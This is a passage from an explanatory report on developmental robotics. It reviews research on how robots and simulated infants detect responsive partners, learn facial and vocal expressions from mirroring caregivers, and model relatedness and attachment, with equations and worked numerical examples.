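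Tanaka and Movellan added a second hidden variable for whether the person believes the robot is responsive. This gives the robot a reason to answer as well as to probe. They also proposed that the robot learn from examples how people come, go and start conversations. It would do this with a hidden Markov model, which infers a changing hidden state from a stream of observations. They reported only preliminary results, including pauses that again averaged six seconds.

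### Smiling in order to be smiled at

Infomax control works out behaviour from a goal. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) used inverse optimal control, which infers goals from behaviour. They analysed weekly recordings of 13 mothers and their infants, made when the infants were 4 to 17 weeks old. To find an infant's goal, they modelled how the mother's smiles depended on the infant's. They then computed the best smile timing for each of four possible goals (both smiling, only the mother, only the infant, neither) and checked which timing was closest to the infant's. They inferred the mothers' goals the same way, with the roles swapped.

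Ten of the 13 mothers behaved as if they wanted mother and infant to smile at the same time, while 11 of the 13 infants behaved as if they wanted only the mother to smile.

If that is the infants' goal, they still need to smile sometimes, because a mother who smiles alone tends to stop after some seconds. A brief, well-timed smile keeps her going. Ruvolo and colleagues do not claim that infants do this knowingly, and they mention other explanations. Infants may be trying to change the mother's expression, whatever it is, or they may stop smiling to calm themselves when the exchange becomes too exciting. The method can only rank the goals that the researchers specify.

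They next put the infants' timing into Diego-San, a childlike robot that could detect and produce smiles. Thirty-two students each spent three minutes with each of four controllers. One used the infant timing, one replayed the robot's smiles from the previous student's session, one mirrored the student's expression, and one, "infant plus", combined the infant timing with a tendency to match the student. The time when only the student was smiling was longest with the infant controller.

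The comparison with the mirroring robot means little, because a robot that always smiles back leaves almost no time in which only the student is smiling. Infant plus has the same problem to a lesser degree. The comparison with the replay controller is the informative one, and the infant timing outperformed that too (p = 0.011). So the timing works on adults other than the infant's mother. This supports the idea that the timing is an effective way to get smiles, though infants could use it without that being its purpose.

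The students, like the mothers, preferred shared smiles. They rated the robot more positively the more time they spent smiling together with it, but time spent smiling alone had no significant relation to the ratings.

### Curiosity without a search for people

In the infomax model, the designer chooses S, the thing the robot is curious about. Researchers have since studied whether general curiosity would lead to people anyway. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, built a simulated room with two balls, a virtual infant and a virtual caregiver that followed a script. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver played hide-and-seek. If the infant pointed at a ball, the caregiver rolled it to the infant or threw it around the room. Otherwise, the caregiver watched.

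Doyle and colleagues tested several forms of curiosity as the infant's reward, with no reward for social contact, and counted how often the infant got the caregiver to play. An infant that acted at random succeeded in 39 per cent of episodes, compared with 91 per cent for one rewarded for novelty and 87 per cent for one rewarded for uncertainty, measured as disagreement among ten predictive models.

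Other kinds of curiosity did worse. Two versions of a reward for learning progress reached 42 and 14 per cent. A reward for surprise, meaning large prediction errors, reached 73 per cent, but the infant then spent most of its time batting a ball between its own arms, because it never became good at predicting where the ball would go. This is a known weakness of rewarding surprise, since a machine can get stuck on anything that stays unpredictable, such as the white noise on an untuned television.

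In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1 to 99 per cent of episodes. Infants with responsive caregivers became much better at predicting the caregiver and the balls in lively scenes, and only slightly worse in quiet ones. This is some of the best evidence here that a responsive partner helps a learner. But the researchers had made the caregiver the source of nearly everything interesting in the room, so a machine that threw balls when the infant pointed at it would presumably have attracted the same curiosity.

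A similar doubt applies to the original mobile experiments. Spisak and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, in which a baby with four limbs repeats movements that have an effect. It ends up moving the limb connected to the mobile most, as real infants do, without predicting anything or looking for contingencies.

Spisak and colleagues take a middle position. Their simulated infant predicts what the mobile will do after each movement. Its interest in that movement jumps to the maximum if the prediction fails and falls a little each time the prediction succeeds. It moved the connected limb more than the others, and moved that limb more when it controlled the mobile than when it received a replay. When Spisak and colleagues stopped it from learning from its prediction errors, it could no longer tell which limb was connected to the mobile.

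That makes prediction necessary in their model, but not in general, since the simpler model works without it. They argue that prediction might explain why some infants briefly move more when the experimenter disconnects the mobile, an effect that other researchers have only sometimes found. For now, an infant's extra kicking shows that control over the mobile affects the infant, but not that the infant is checking whether something out there is responding, let alone looking for a person.

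### From responsiveness to empathy

Suppose Robovie-M is standing next to the boy who has scraped his knee. His sobs do not follow the robot's sounds, so it treats them as background noise and goes quiet, as it would if someone had greeted it first. If he happened to answer its next sound, it would adopt its attentive posture. It would do the same if he answered with a laugh, because nothing in the model represents how he feels.

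The reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the boy's company either. A P of 0.99 and a P of 0.01 both leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the robot scores as well for finding out that nobody is there as for finding the boy. Butko and Movellan acknowledge that, on a pure infomax account, Baby-9 would be just as happy to learn that the robot was unresponsive, as long as he was sure. A designer could reward a high P instead, which would come close to the need for relatedness that other researchers built into their robots. The robot would then seek company, but it would get as much reward from a boy who responded by crying as from one who responded cheerfully.

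In the smile study, Ruvolo and colleagues inferred that infants time their smiles to get smiles while giving as few as possible, so the study is not clearly closer to empathy, even though smiles express feelings. This strategy does not make infants selfish, since an infant may share its mother's pleasure while its own face is at rest. The timing of smiles cannot show whether it does. Diego-San's case is clearer because its controller contained only the timing. A student's smile affected when the robot smiled next, but the robot had no mood-like internal state that the smile could improve.

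Contingency seeking lets a robot find partners it can learn from socially. A robot that strengthens the link between its own pleasure and any smile it sees will learn meaningless associations from a television, where people smile regardless of how the robot is doing. If it first checks who responds to it, it can learn from those people and ignore the rest. The infants in the 1986 study did something like this when they looked where the responsive box had turned. A caregiver who mirrors an infant's expressions would be a particularly useful partner. But this check is not enough to pick out beings with feelings, since Watson's mobile also passed it.

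## Learning feelings from a caregiver who mirrors them, 2006 to 2015

Caregivers usually mirror an infant's feelings. They smile at a smiling infant and put on a sad face for a crying one, often exaggerating the expression. This is more informative than the response of a mobile that turns the same way whether the infant kicks in delight or in fury. Psychologists treat mirroring as part of intuitive parenting, the help that parents give infants without planning to. Researchers in Osaka, Kyoto and Cergy, near Paris, built robots that used mirroring, or something close to it, to learn which expressions go with which feelings.

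### Social biofeedback theory

An infant cannot see its own face, so when it feels bad and frowns, it has no obvious way to connect the feeling with a frown on someone else.

In the 1990s, György Gergely and John Watson, the psychologist behind the mobile experiments, proposed that caregivers supply the connection. They named their social biofeedback theory after a medical technique in which patients watch a display of something they cannot normally feel, such as their blood pressure. Some patients learn this way to notice the faint sensations that go with high pressure. For the infant, the caregiver's face serves as the display. The caregiver makes a sad face when the infant is upset and stops when the infant calms down. The infant gradually learns which of its sensations belong together as one state, and what that state looks like on a face.

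When a mother mirrors her infant's sadness, the infant could take her sad face to mean that she is sad herself. Gergely and Watson think this is why caregivers exaggerate the expressions they mirror, which the two researchers call marking. A marked sad face looks different from the one the mother makes when she is sad, so the infant does not take it for the mother's feeling. The marked face also depends on what the infant does, so the infant connects the expression with itself.

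Infants care about timing, as the theory requires. *Emotions as a dynamical system* (Hasson, Gaussier and Boucenna, 2011) describes experiments in which infants became upset when an adult suddenly held a still face. In other experiments, mothers and babies saw each other over a video link, and the babies lost interest when the researchers delayed the picture.

Adults also seem to mirror expressions involuntarily while trying to recognise them, even when the expressions are not human. Nadel, Simon and colleagues (2006), in *Human responses to an expressive robot*, found that children and adults resonated more with moving expressions than with static ones, whether a person or a robot made them.

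*Robots grow up* (2016), a Robohub essay by the roboticist Angelica Lim, cites a study of people who had grown up in Eastern European orphanages with little social interaction. They had difficulty matching faces to happy, sad and fearful scenarios, though not to angry ones. The theory predicts difficulties like these, but the children had missed much more than mirroring, which could also explain the results.

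Other findings suggest that mirroring does not fully explain how infants learn feelings. Infants probably notice changes in facial expression within days of birth, before a caregiver has had much time to teach them. Newborns also cry when they hear other newborns cry, which suggests that at least one kind of emotional contagion does not need months of practice. On the other hand, telling two expressions apart is easier than knowing what either one feels like, and infants do not reliably distinguish expressions other than smiles until six or seven months, which leaves plenty of time for learning.

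Lim also mentions Paul Ekman's finding that people in an isolated community in Papua New Guinea could match standard expressions to the situations that would cause them. This counts against the idea that each culture invents its own expressions. The finding is less of a problem for Gergely and Watson's theory, which assumes that infants produce expressions a caregiver can recognise and copy. If caregivers everywhere mirror these expressions, people everywhere will learn similar connections.

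None of these findings isolates the effect of copying. A delayed video disrupts the timing of every response, including those that don't copy the infant. A better experiment, which robots make possible, would compare caregivers who all respond promptly, some with a matching expression and some with a different one.

### Watanabe's drawn face

Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007) modeled this kind of learning in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*. Their "robot" was a computer-drawn face, and a person played the caregiver.

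The robot's internal state is a point on Russell's plane, S = (p, a), where p is pleasure and a is arousal. Outside stimuli push the state around, and when they stop, it relaxes towards neutral. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

S ← (1 − λ)S + r

where r is the push from a stimulus and λ is the fraction of the state that fades at each step. If λ is 0.2, a robot at (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.4, 0.4) once nothing is happening to it. The designers also decided which expression the drawn face shows in each state, so a pleased robot smiles, and the caregiver sees this and smiles back.

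The robot then has to sort the faces it sees. Watanabe and colleagues used a self-organising map, a grid of units that each store a typical picture. For every training picture x, the program finds the unit whose stored picture mᵢ is most similar, then moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards x:

mᵢ ← mᵢ + εhᵢ(x − mᵢ)

Here ε is a learning rate, and hᵢ is largest for the best-matching unit and smaller for units further away. After many pictures, neighbouring units store similar faces. The team trained the map in advance, so the robot could tell a smile from a frown before its first lesson, but neither expression affected how it felt.

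The lesson itself uses the Hebbian rule, here between a face unit with activity xᵢ and a unit with activity yⱼ that represents part of the state plane:

Δwᵢⱼ = ηxᵢyⱼ

After learning, a seen face adds a push of its own, r_o (the "o" can stand for "other"):

S ← (1 − λ)S + r + r_o

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has only two states, pleased at (0.8, 0.4) and upset at (−0.8, 0.6), and spends ten episodes in each. The caregiver smiles in nine of the pleased episodes and one of the upset ones. With η = 0.1 and activities of 1, the smile unit ends up with a weight of 0.9 to the pleased state and 0.1 to the upset one. A smile then brings back the weighted average of the two states:

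0.9 × (0.8, 0.4) + 0.1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.42)

If λ is 0.2 and r_o is 0.2 times this average, a neutral robot that sees a smile has a state of (0.13, 0.08) after one step and (0.43, 0.28) after five. The state approaches (0.64, 0.42) if the caregiver keeps smiling. The robot starts to smile too, since its expression follows its state.

Watanabe and colleagues report that this is what happened: after learning, the robot responded to the caregiver's state when it saw the caregiver's face, and showed its own state in return. Neither their abstract nor Asada's later account of the study gives an accuracy figure or mentions a control condition, such as a caregiver who smiled at random. The study is a demonstration that the mechanism can work, and it leaves open how reliably it does. (Ogino later reused the learned map in a robot that needs company.)

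### How much the drawn face learned

The designers supplied the state plane, the robot's expressions, the categories of faces and a cooperative human. The robot learned which state goes with which face. With five kinds of face and two numbers for each, for example, it would learn ten numbers. A designer could have typed these in, but the model is interesting because the robot learned them by using its own state as the label for each face.

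In Gergely and Watson's theory, the infant starts with vague sensations and learns from the caregiver what state it is in. But Watanabe's robot has exact values for its pleasure and arousal from the start, so it only has to learn about other people's faces.

The equations above also have no role for marking. An exaggerated smile may be easier to classify, but the robot has no way to treat it differently from a sincere one. This could cause trouble. Suppose the caregiver's expression is m times as strong as the robot's state, and the learned push is g times the strength of the expression. With no other stimulus, the state then changes by

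S ← (1 − λ + gm)S

With λ and g both at 0.2 and an exaggeration of m = 1.5, the bracket equals 1.1, so the robot's distress grows by 10% at every step because its caregiver keeps making sad faces at it. Real infants often calm down when a caregiver does this, so they must do something that this simple model leaves out. It would help if the robot treated a marked expression as different from a real one.

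Watanabe and colleagues call the robot's response sympathy, meaning what this report calls emotional empathy. Asada later described the learning as a development from emotional contagion to emotional empathy. That description seems too generous, because emotional empathy requires the self-other distinction, and here r_o is added to the same sum as every other influence. If the robot sees the boy with the scraped knee crying, it becomes upset, but it has no record of whether the upset came from him or from something that happened to it.

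In Asada's sketch of how a brain might do the same job, the amygdala holds the learner's own emotional state and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex holds a reflection of the caregiver's. A robot with two such stores could compare them. Asada presents the sketch as approximate because it combines brain studies that used different tasks.

### The robot head in Cergy

Philippe Gaussier's group at the ETIS laboratory in Cergy used a physical robot head with a camera. According to EUTOPIA (2026), Sofiane Boucenna began doctoral work there by asking whether a robot could learn to recognise human expressions on its own.

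Boucenna, Gaussier and colleagues started from a mathematical argument, given in *Imitation as a Communication Tool for Online Facial Expression Learning and Recognition* (2010), that parents must imitate their baby if it learns expressions by linking what it sees to what it feels and does. Nobody gives the baby labels such as "sad", so it has to use its own state as the label. That only works if the face it sees usually matches that state.

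According to this argument, the baby needs matching faces, but imitation is only one way to get them. If a door slams, mother and baby may both look startled, and the baby can learn from this even though neither copied the other. Imitation probably provides more matches, because a parent can do it all day.

In the experiments, the robot adopts an internal state, shows the corresponding expression, and a person copies it. The program does not look for a face. It picks out corners and ends of lines anywhere in the image, which on a face are often the eyebrows and lips, and cuts out a small patch around each. It then compares each patch with those in memory. D'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching a Robot to Read Faces*, give the measure of similarity as

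similarity = 1 − (1/N) Σ |Wᵢ − Iᵢ|

where W is the stored patch, I is the new one and N is the number of values in each. Patches unlike anything in memory become new entries.

The robot uses the patches to predict its own state. The connection from patch i to state j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε · VFᵢ · (ISⱼ − ISPⱼ)

VFᵢ is how strongly patch i is present, ISⱼ is the robot's actual state, and ISPⱼ is the state it predicted from the image. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If the robot is happy (IS = 1), sees an upturned corner of a mouth (VF = 1) and has no prediction yet (ISP = 0), then with ε = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1. Next time the prediction is 0.1, so the weight rises by only 0.09. Unlike the basic Hebbian rule, this rule stops strengthening a connection once the prediction is correct.

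The method also lets the robot find faces. An image patch showing the corner of a mouth helps predict the robot's state, because the caregiver mirrors that state, but the corner of a bookshelf looks the same whatever the state. The robot can therefore treat anything containing patches that predict expressions as a face. Most systems detect a face before reading its expression, and the group's own earlier systems needed supervised training to do this. *A Robot Learns the Facial Expressions Recognition and Face/Non-face Discrimination* (Boucenna, Gaussier and colleagues, 2014) suggests that infants, too, may learn to recognise expressions before they learn to recognise faces. This prediction is surprising, and a robot that can learn in this order does not show that infants do. The method also has practical weaknesses. For example, dark hair around a pale face can attract most of the robot's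 attention, leaving few patches from the face itself.

People also mirror the robot imperfectly, because they sometimes misread it and always need a moment to react. If the robot holds each expression for two seconds and the person lags by half a second, a quarter of the images have the wrong label. The rule still works if the robot varies the order of its expressions. A smile will then predict happiness with a strength of about 0.75, with the remaining 0.25 spread across the other four states.

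A person who walks away is a bigger problem, because the robot would go on learning from an empty room. The group therefore had the robot learn the rhythm of the exchange. A set of 15 simulated neurons, each most active after a different delay, lets the robot predict when the next change should come. If the timing of what it sees doesn't match its own expressions, it stops learning. This performs part of the function of Movellan's contingency detector with much less calculation, but the robot does not choose its actions to find out who is there.

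Hasson and colleagues had ten people imitate the robot head for two minutes each, after which the head imitated them. The team tested the head on 32 images of each person making each expression, 1,600 images in all, and reported that it could recognise and mimic sadness, happiness, anger, surprise and a neutral face.

D'Urso and colleagues give clearer numbers for a later version of the game. Eighteen people copied each of five expressions five times. When the robot could use the whole face, it recognised individual expressions between 65 and 85 per cent of the time and averaged about 70 per cent, against 20 by guessing. The average fell to about 35 per cent when the robot learned from whole faces but then concentrated on the mouth, and was just below 50 per cent when it concentrated on the mouth during learning too. In both studies the roles reversed after the learning phase, so the robot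 was apparently tested on the people it had learned from, and recognising strangers' expressions would be harder.

### Learning a face without a caregiver

A robot can learn to make facial expressions without a caregiver. In *Learning to Make Facial Expressions* (2009), Wu, Butko and colleagues gave a robot head with 31 independent movements video feedback on its own face. In under an hour, it learned which motor commands produced which expressions. But the feedback came from software that could already recognise expressions, so the robot did not have to learn to interpret what its face was showing.

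Infants have neither for most of the day. An earlier project at MIT was closer to their situation. In *Learning From and About Others*, Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues worked towards a robot that would learn to imitate facial expressions by playing simple copying games with a person.

### Using the expressions

Once a robot can recognise facial expressions, people can use them to teach it other things. Hasson and colleagues connected their robot head to a mobile robot that moved around an area three metres square. A person smiled when the robot was heading the right way and looked angry when it was not. After three to five minutes, the robot could reach the place the person had in mind from various starting points. In another test, a single angry face was enough to teach it to avoid a place.

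A child who is unsure about a dog looks at a parent's face before touching it, which developmental psychologists call social referencing. The robot cannot tell from a smile alone whether the caregiver approves of its direction or of the place it is in. If the caregiver looks angry because the robot is leaving its charger, the robot could learn to avoid the charger. Hasson and colleagues suggest treating the moment an expression appears as feedback on the action, and the whole time it lasts as feedback on the place.

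The robot responds to what a person feels without being concerned for the person. Its designers made a happy face reinforce its behaviour, so the face works as a reward. The robot also did not develop its own emotions, because the team had connected pain to sadness and frustration to anger. Hasson and colleagues ask whether such a robot really feels anything or is "just an engineering trick". They concede that the architecture is not good enough for a purely behavioural answer, since it cannot form categories for new emotional situations.

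In 2014, Boucenna and colleagues wrote that their scenario could involve only low-level resonance and perhaps sympathy, because empathy requires distinguishing oneself from the other person. In *Mirroring*, Boucenna, Andry and Gaussier (2016) argue that simple imitation emerges because their robot cannot make this distinction. If the robot mistakes a person's raised arm for its own, it moves its arm to correct the apparent error, which looks like imitation to an onlooker.

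### MEI and the voice

At Kyoto University, Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno used voices instead of faces. Adults speak to infants in a slow, melodic and exaggerated way called infant-directed speech or motherese. *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers* (Lim and Okuno, 2015) starts from the social constructivist view that people acquire emotional behaviour through experience. Lim and Okuno called their robot MEI, for "multimodal emotional intelligence".

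MEI has two basic bodily conditions: "flourishing", when its battery, motors and temperature are all in order, and "distress", when, for instance, its battery is low or a motor is hot. This resembles WAMOEBA's danger score, but in MEI the caregiver responds to the condition. The caregiver plays with MEI and praises it when it is flourishing, and comforts it when it is in distress, saying something like "poor robot" in a slow, sorrowful voice.

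According to Lim, human caregivers mostly comfort infants in the first three months, praise them more from about six months, when they are learning new skills, and begin to forbid things at around nine months, when they start to crawl. Comforting speech sounds similar to sad speech, praise to happy speech, and prohibition to angry speech.

An "artificial insula" links body and voice. It is named after a brain region that monitors the body's condition and contributes to feelings such as pain and disgust. Lim and Yalçin explain the idea with a robot whose red light blinks when its battery is low. An engineer could connect the battery directly to the light. With an insula, a low battery first registers as something bad, which turns on the light. Getting stuck also registers as bad and turns on the same light. If the robot learns to associate a caregiver's comforting voice with that common signal,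 it can use the association whatever the cause of the trouble.

While a caregiver spoke, MEI moved and vocalised in time with the speech and built a statistical model of the voices it heard in each condition, flourishing and distress. It could then classify a new voice by which model it fitted better. After these interactions, MEI associated new happy voices with flourishing 90 per cent of the time and new sad voices with distress 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version trained on the calls adults use to get an infant's attention could also recognise fear in adult voices.

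Lim and Okuno (2014) extended the voice model to gesture and gait in *The MEI Robot*. They could do this because they described sound and movement in the same terms: speed, intensity, irregularity and extent. A sad person tends to speak and walk slowly, so a model of sad voices contains some information about sad walking.

The results show that infant-directed speech contains enough information for a machine to learn something about adult emotion, but they are weaker evidence that infants learn this way. Comforting voices sound like sad ones, and the experimenters played them to MEI when it was in distress, so this pairing gave MEI most of the information it needed.

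MEI also shows that learning does not depend on copying. A caregiver who soothes a crying infant is not imitating its cry. A Hebbian robot would learn just as quickly from a caregiver who stuck out her tongue every time it was happy, and it would then become happy whenever a stranger stuck out a tongue at it. Consistency is enough to teach the robot a connection, but the robot can only understand people besides its caregiver if that connection matches how they express their feelings.

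MEI may have an advantage over the drawn face because its battery level is separate from the signal in its insula. A sad voice can affect the signal but not the battery. Lim, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, accepts that the mental picture of the body can show distress when the body is fine. A robot built like this could check its battery and motors whenever it registered distress and, if they were fine, would have some reason to look for the cause in someone else.

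### Caregivers who mirror badly

All these robots depend on a human who responds appropriately, which not every human does. The illustrative numbers for Watanabe's robot show what it would learn from other caregivers. As before, the robot spends ten episodes pleased and ten upset.

| Caregiver | Smiles when it is pleased | Smiles when it is upset | State that a smile later brings back |
|---|---|---|---|
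| Mirrors well | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | (0.64, 0.42) |
| Smiles at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | (0, 0.5) |
| Smiles at its distress | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | (−0.64, 0.58) |
| Is never there | 0 | 0 | none |

If the robot learned from a caregiver who responded at random, a smile makes it more alert but neither happier nor sadder. If its caregiver smiled when it was distressed, a smile upsets it. If it had no caregiver, faces have no effect on it. Of the four conditions, this last one may be the closest to that of the children in the orphanages.

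Checking for contingency would let the robot avoid learning when the caregiver is absent, and might also help when she responds at random. It would not help with a caregiver who smiles at distress, because her responses are prompt and highly predictable. The Cergy robot, using its rhythm check, would classify her as a good partner.

Lim tried a milder version of this. When a caregiver had scolded MEI for being in distress, the robot later expressed distress with the intense, aggressive patterns of anger. When the caregiver had been sympathetic, it expressed distress with a slow voice and movements, as a sad person would. Of the studies discussed here, this comes closest to the experiment that isn't permitted with infants, because it changed the caregiver's behaviour and kept the robot the same.

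Lim compares the scolded robot to infants who experience negative parenting and show more anger and frustration. With infants, the influence may also run the other way, because an easily frustrated baby can wear out a patient parent. Temperament cannot explain MEI's anger. The robot builds its expressions from the voices it hears, so an angry teacher was bound to make it sound angry. The experiment shows what happens if emotional expression develops this way, but not how far it does in children.

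A scolded robot may also misread people. If it has learned to associate distress with angry voices, it may not recognize a hurt boy's quiet crying as distress. Having more caregivers would make this less likely, since each person's habits would have less influence. Robots can also start from what other robots have learned, as Lim and Yalçin point out. A badly raised robot could therefore receive the memories of a well raised one, but only if someone noticed that its upbringing had gone wrong.

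## Robots that need company: relatedness and attachment, 2004 to 2014

The robots that learned from mirroring had no drive to seek company. When a caregiver walked away, the robot head in Cergy stopped learning but did nothing to bring her back, whereas infants usually protest. Groups in Osaka and at the University of Hertfordshire built robots that were worse off without human company and could act to get it.

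### The still-face experiment

Psychologists can show how much infants care about a response by having an adult withhold it. Edward Tronick and colleagues designed the still-face experiment for this in 1978, and Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg counted over 80 studies that had used it in *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (2009). *The role of infants’ mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* describes a version in which a mother plays with her infant as usual for two minutes, then turns away for 15 seconds. She turns back and looks at the infant for two minutes without speaking or changing her expression, then starts playing again.

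Graham, Blissett and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of maternal depression in the Still-Face Paradigm*, report that infants typically show less pleasure and more negative emotion during the still face, and look at the adult less. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, found averted gaze and more crying in a study of 84 newborns no more than four days old, so the reaction does not require months of experience with a parent.

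Not every infant reacts this way. In *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry* (2024), 68 per cent of infants showed the effect in their positive emotions and 53 per cent in their negative ones. The strength of the effect also varies between cultures. *Universality without uniformity* reports that, at three months, Kichwa infants in rural Ecuador looked away from a still-faced experimenter more than infants in Münster, Germany, did.

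Ogino, Nishikawa and Asada (2013), in *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child*, point out that infants show the still-face effect with strangers but not with objects, which is evidence that they don't simply find a blank face boring. Infants may also clap or reach for the adult, apparently to restart the exchange.

### Relatedness as a number

Ogino and colleagues wanted to model why an infant seeks contact. They drew on self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci list three basic needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness, the sense of being close to someone. In the model, relatedness is a number that rises, up to a maximum of 1, when two partners share feelings.

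The robot's internal state is again a pair (p, a) of pleasure and arousal. It reads its partner's state, (pₒ, aₒ), from the partner's face, using a learned map like the one in Watanabe's drawn face. The similarity of the two states is their inner product:

sim = p·pₒ + a·aₒ

Relatedness then changes at each step by

rel ← (1 − 0.006)·rel + 0.025·sim

It fades by 0.6 per cent per step, so the partners have to keep sharing feelings to maintain it. Relatedness also controls how much of the partner's feeling the robot catches:

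contagion = rel × (pₒ, aₒ)

If the crying boy is at (−0.8, 0.8), a robot with a relatedness of 0.1 to him gets a push of (−0.08, 0.08), while one with a relatedness of 0.9 gets (−0.72, 0.72). Under the simpler contagion rule, which uses a fixed fraction k, a robot would respond to the boy and to a close friend in the same way.

Three more quantities affect how the robot feels. Novelty is high when the partner moves in a way the robot did not predict, and it does not depend on relatedness. Stress occurs when a close partner stops sharing feelings:

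stress = rel × exp(−5·sim)

Stress is 1 if relatedness is 1 and similarity drops to 0, but there is no stress if relatedness is 0. Expectation is relatedness multiplied by the recent change in q·pₒ, where q is the probability that the robot acts. Expectation is positive when the robot becomes more active while its partner becomes more pleased, and negative when the partner's pleasure suddenly disappears.

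For the infant, these quantities set a target for each part of its state:

arousal target = 0.5·novelty + 2·stress + contagion

pleasure target = 0.45·rel + 40·expectation + contagion

At each step, the state moves 3 per cent of the way towards these targets. A simulated parent works the same way, but Ogino and colleagues set its weights for stress and expectation to zero, so an unresponsive infant does not affect its state through either.

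### The still-face test and five parents

The infant in the first experiment was an animated figure on a laptop with a camera. It could look calm, laugh, look surprised, cry, and wave its arms in appeal. An experimenter waved a red object and made faces at the figure for two minutes, held still with a blank face for two minutes, and then resumed.

The infant's relatedness reached 1 after 118 seconds, fell to 0.33 by the end of the still face, and recovered during the reunion. When the experimenter's face went blank, the infant's arousal rose sharply, its pleasure fell, and it became much more likely to wave its arms.

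Most of this follows directly from what the designers wrote. When relatedness is 1, the stress term raises the arousal target by up to 2 as soon as sharing stops. Expectation has a weight of 40, so a fall of only 0.02 in q·pₒ lowers the pleasure target by 0.8. The experiment shows that these terms together can produce something like the still-face effect, but it is weak evidence that infants react for the same reasons. In the standard effect, infants also look away from the blank face, and Ogino and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual infant does not.

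It is less obvious from the equations that the infant will look surprised before it smiles. This happens because novelty can arouse it immediately, while pleasure comes only after relatedness has built up.

In a second experiment, Ogino and colleagues replaced the human with a simulated parent that could move an object in three ways, and compared five kinds of parent.

| Parent | Infant's relatedness |
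|---|---|
| Follows the model throughout | Rises to 1 and stays there |
| Follows the model, then holds a still face, then resumes | Rises to 1, falls, recovers |
| Always makes the same movement | Rises to 0.1, then declines |
| Shows random feelings and makes random movements | Stays low |
| Has its own relatedness fixed at 0 | Levels off at about 0.2 |

The parent that always makes the same movement soon bores the infant, which leaves little arousal to share. The random parent is exciting, but its feelings rarely match the infant's for long. The last parent can share the infant's excitement, but without relatedness it takes no pleasure in the contact, so the two have little pleasure to share. It also keeps trying new things, changing its movement 96 times, compared with 41 times for the normal parent.

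Ogino and colleagues conclude that an agent that seeks relatedness needs a partner who seeks it too. I find this more interesting than the still-face result because it is not built into any single equation. However, the model has trouble with a parent who is delighted from the start. Relatedness falls because the infant is not yet as happy as the parent. Ogino and colleagues suggest adding a term for the parent's prior wish to interact.

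### What counts as similar

An inner product is large when two states point in the same direction and both are strong. It therefore rewards intensity as well as agreement:

- Two partners who are both pleased, at (0.8, 0.4), have a similarity of 0.80.
- Two who are both upset, at (−0.8, 0.6), have a similarity of 1.00.
- Two who are both almost neutral, at (0.1, 0.1), have a similarity of 0.02, although they feel exactly the same.
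- A delighted partner at (0.3, 0.9) and a frightened one at (−0.3, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.72.

In this example, crying together builds relatedness faster than laughing together. Suppose something keeps the parent upset at (−0.8, 0.6). Once the infant's relatedness reaches 1, its pleasure target is 0.45 − 0.8 = −0.35, so it stays mildly unhappy. The two states are easily similar enough to keep relatedness at its maximum.

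That is not necessarily a mistake, since people do grow closer through shared grief. But it means we can't tell from high relatedness whether either partner is doing well.

### What the actions are for

Feelings and actions have separate rewards in this model. When the parent chooses a movement, its reward is

R = aₒ + 0.3·rel

where aₒ is the infant's arousal. The infant's reward for acting is simply its own arousal. Nobody's pleasure appears in either reward.

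A parent with this reward will learn to do things that excite the infant, such as waving a toy in a new way. The reward doesn't distinguish delight from fright, and it discourages soothing. Calming a crying infant from an arousal of 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.6, and even a rise in relatedness from 0 to 1 would add back only 0.3. This did no harm in the simulations, where the parent could only move an object around. A robot that could also make loud noises or take toys away might learn to keep a child crying.

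Contagion does not solve this. The parent's own pleasure falls when the infant is unhappy, and this shows on its face, but that pleasure is not part of its reward for acting either, so the parent can share the infant's distress without being rewarded for ending it.

The infant's reward is odd in a different way, because the stress of a still face raises the infant's arousal, and so the stress acts as a reward for waving its arms. Ogino and colleagues base this on evidence that some dopamine neurons respond to important events whether they are good or bad. That may explain why an infant becomes more active, but the infant is not acting to restore relatedness. It "needs" relatedness mainly in the sense that it feels worse without it.

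A designer could base the parent's reward on the infant's pleasure instead of its arousal. The parent would then have a reason to soothe the infant, but that reason would come from an explicit reward for another's welfare, not from the parent's own development.

### Robots that call for comfort

Lola Cañamero's group at Hertfordshire started from attachment theory. Its founder, the psychiatrist John Bowlby, described the caregiver as a secure base from which an infant explores and to which it returns when distressed. Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had also drawn on Bowlby. He gave a robot an object of attachment and a level of comfort that depended partly on how familiar the robot's situation was.

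In *From Imprinting to Adaptation* (2005), Blanchard and Cañamero drew on the behaviour of goslings, which form a lasting attachment to something they see soon after hatching. Their wheeled robot learned how far away a caregiver should be, and moved forwards or backwards to restore that distance. In the extended design, it learned an average of the distances it had experienced, weighted by its comfort level at the time. Touch provided comfort. Suppose the robot spends three moments a metre from a caregiver with a comfort of 0.1, and one moment at 20 centimetres, being stroked, with a comfort of 0.7. The plain average is 80 centimetres, but the weighted average is 44, so the robot will try to stay closer.

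Later robots from the group used a caregiver to cope with new things. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, had a small humanoid, Nao, walk along a table and learn the objects on it. Two neural networks tried to recall and classify what the robot saw, and the worse they did, the higher its stimulation, Stim. Without comfort, arousal A is a running average of stimulation:

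A ← (5A + Stim)/6

When comfort C is above 0.1, arousal falls instead:

A ← A − 0.6·C

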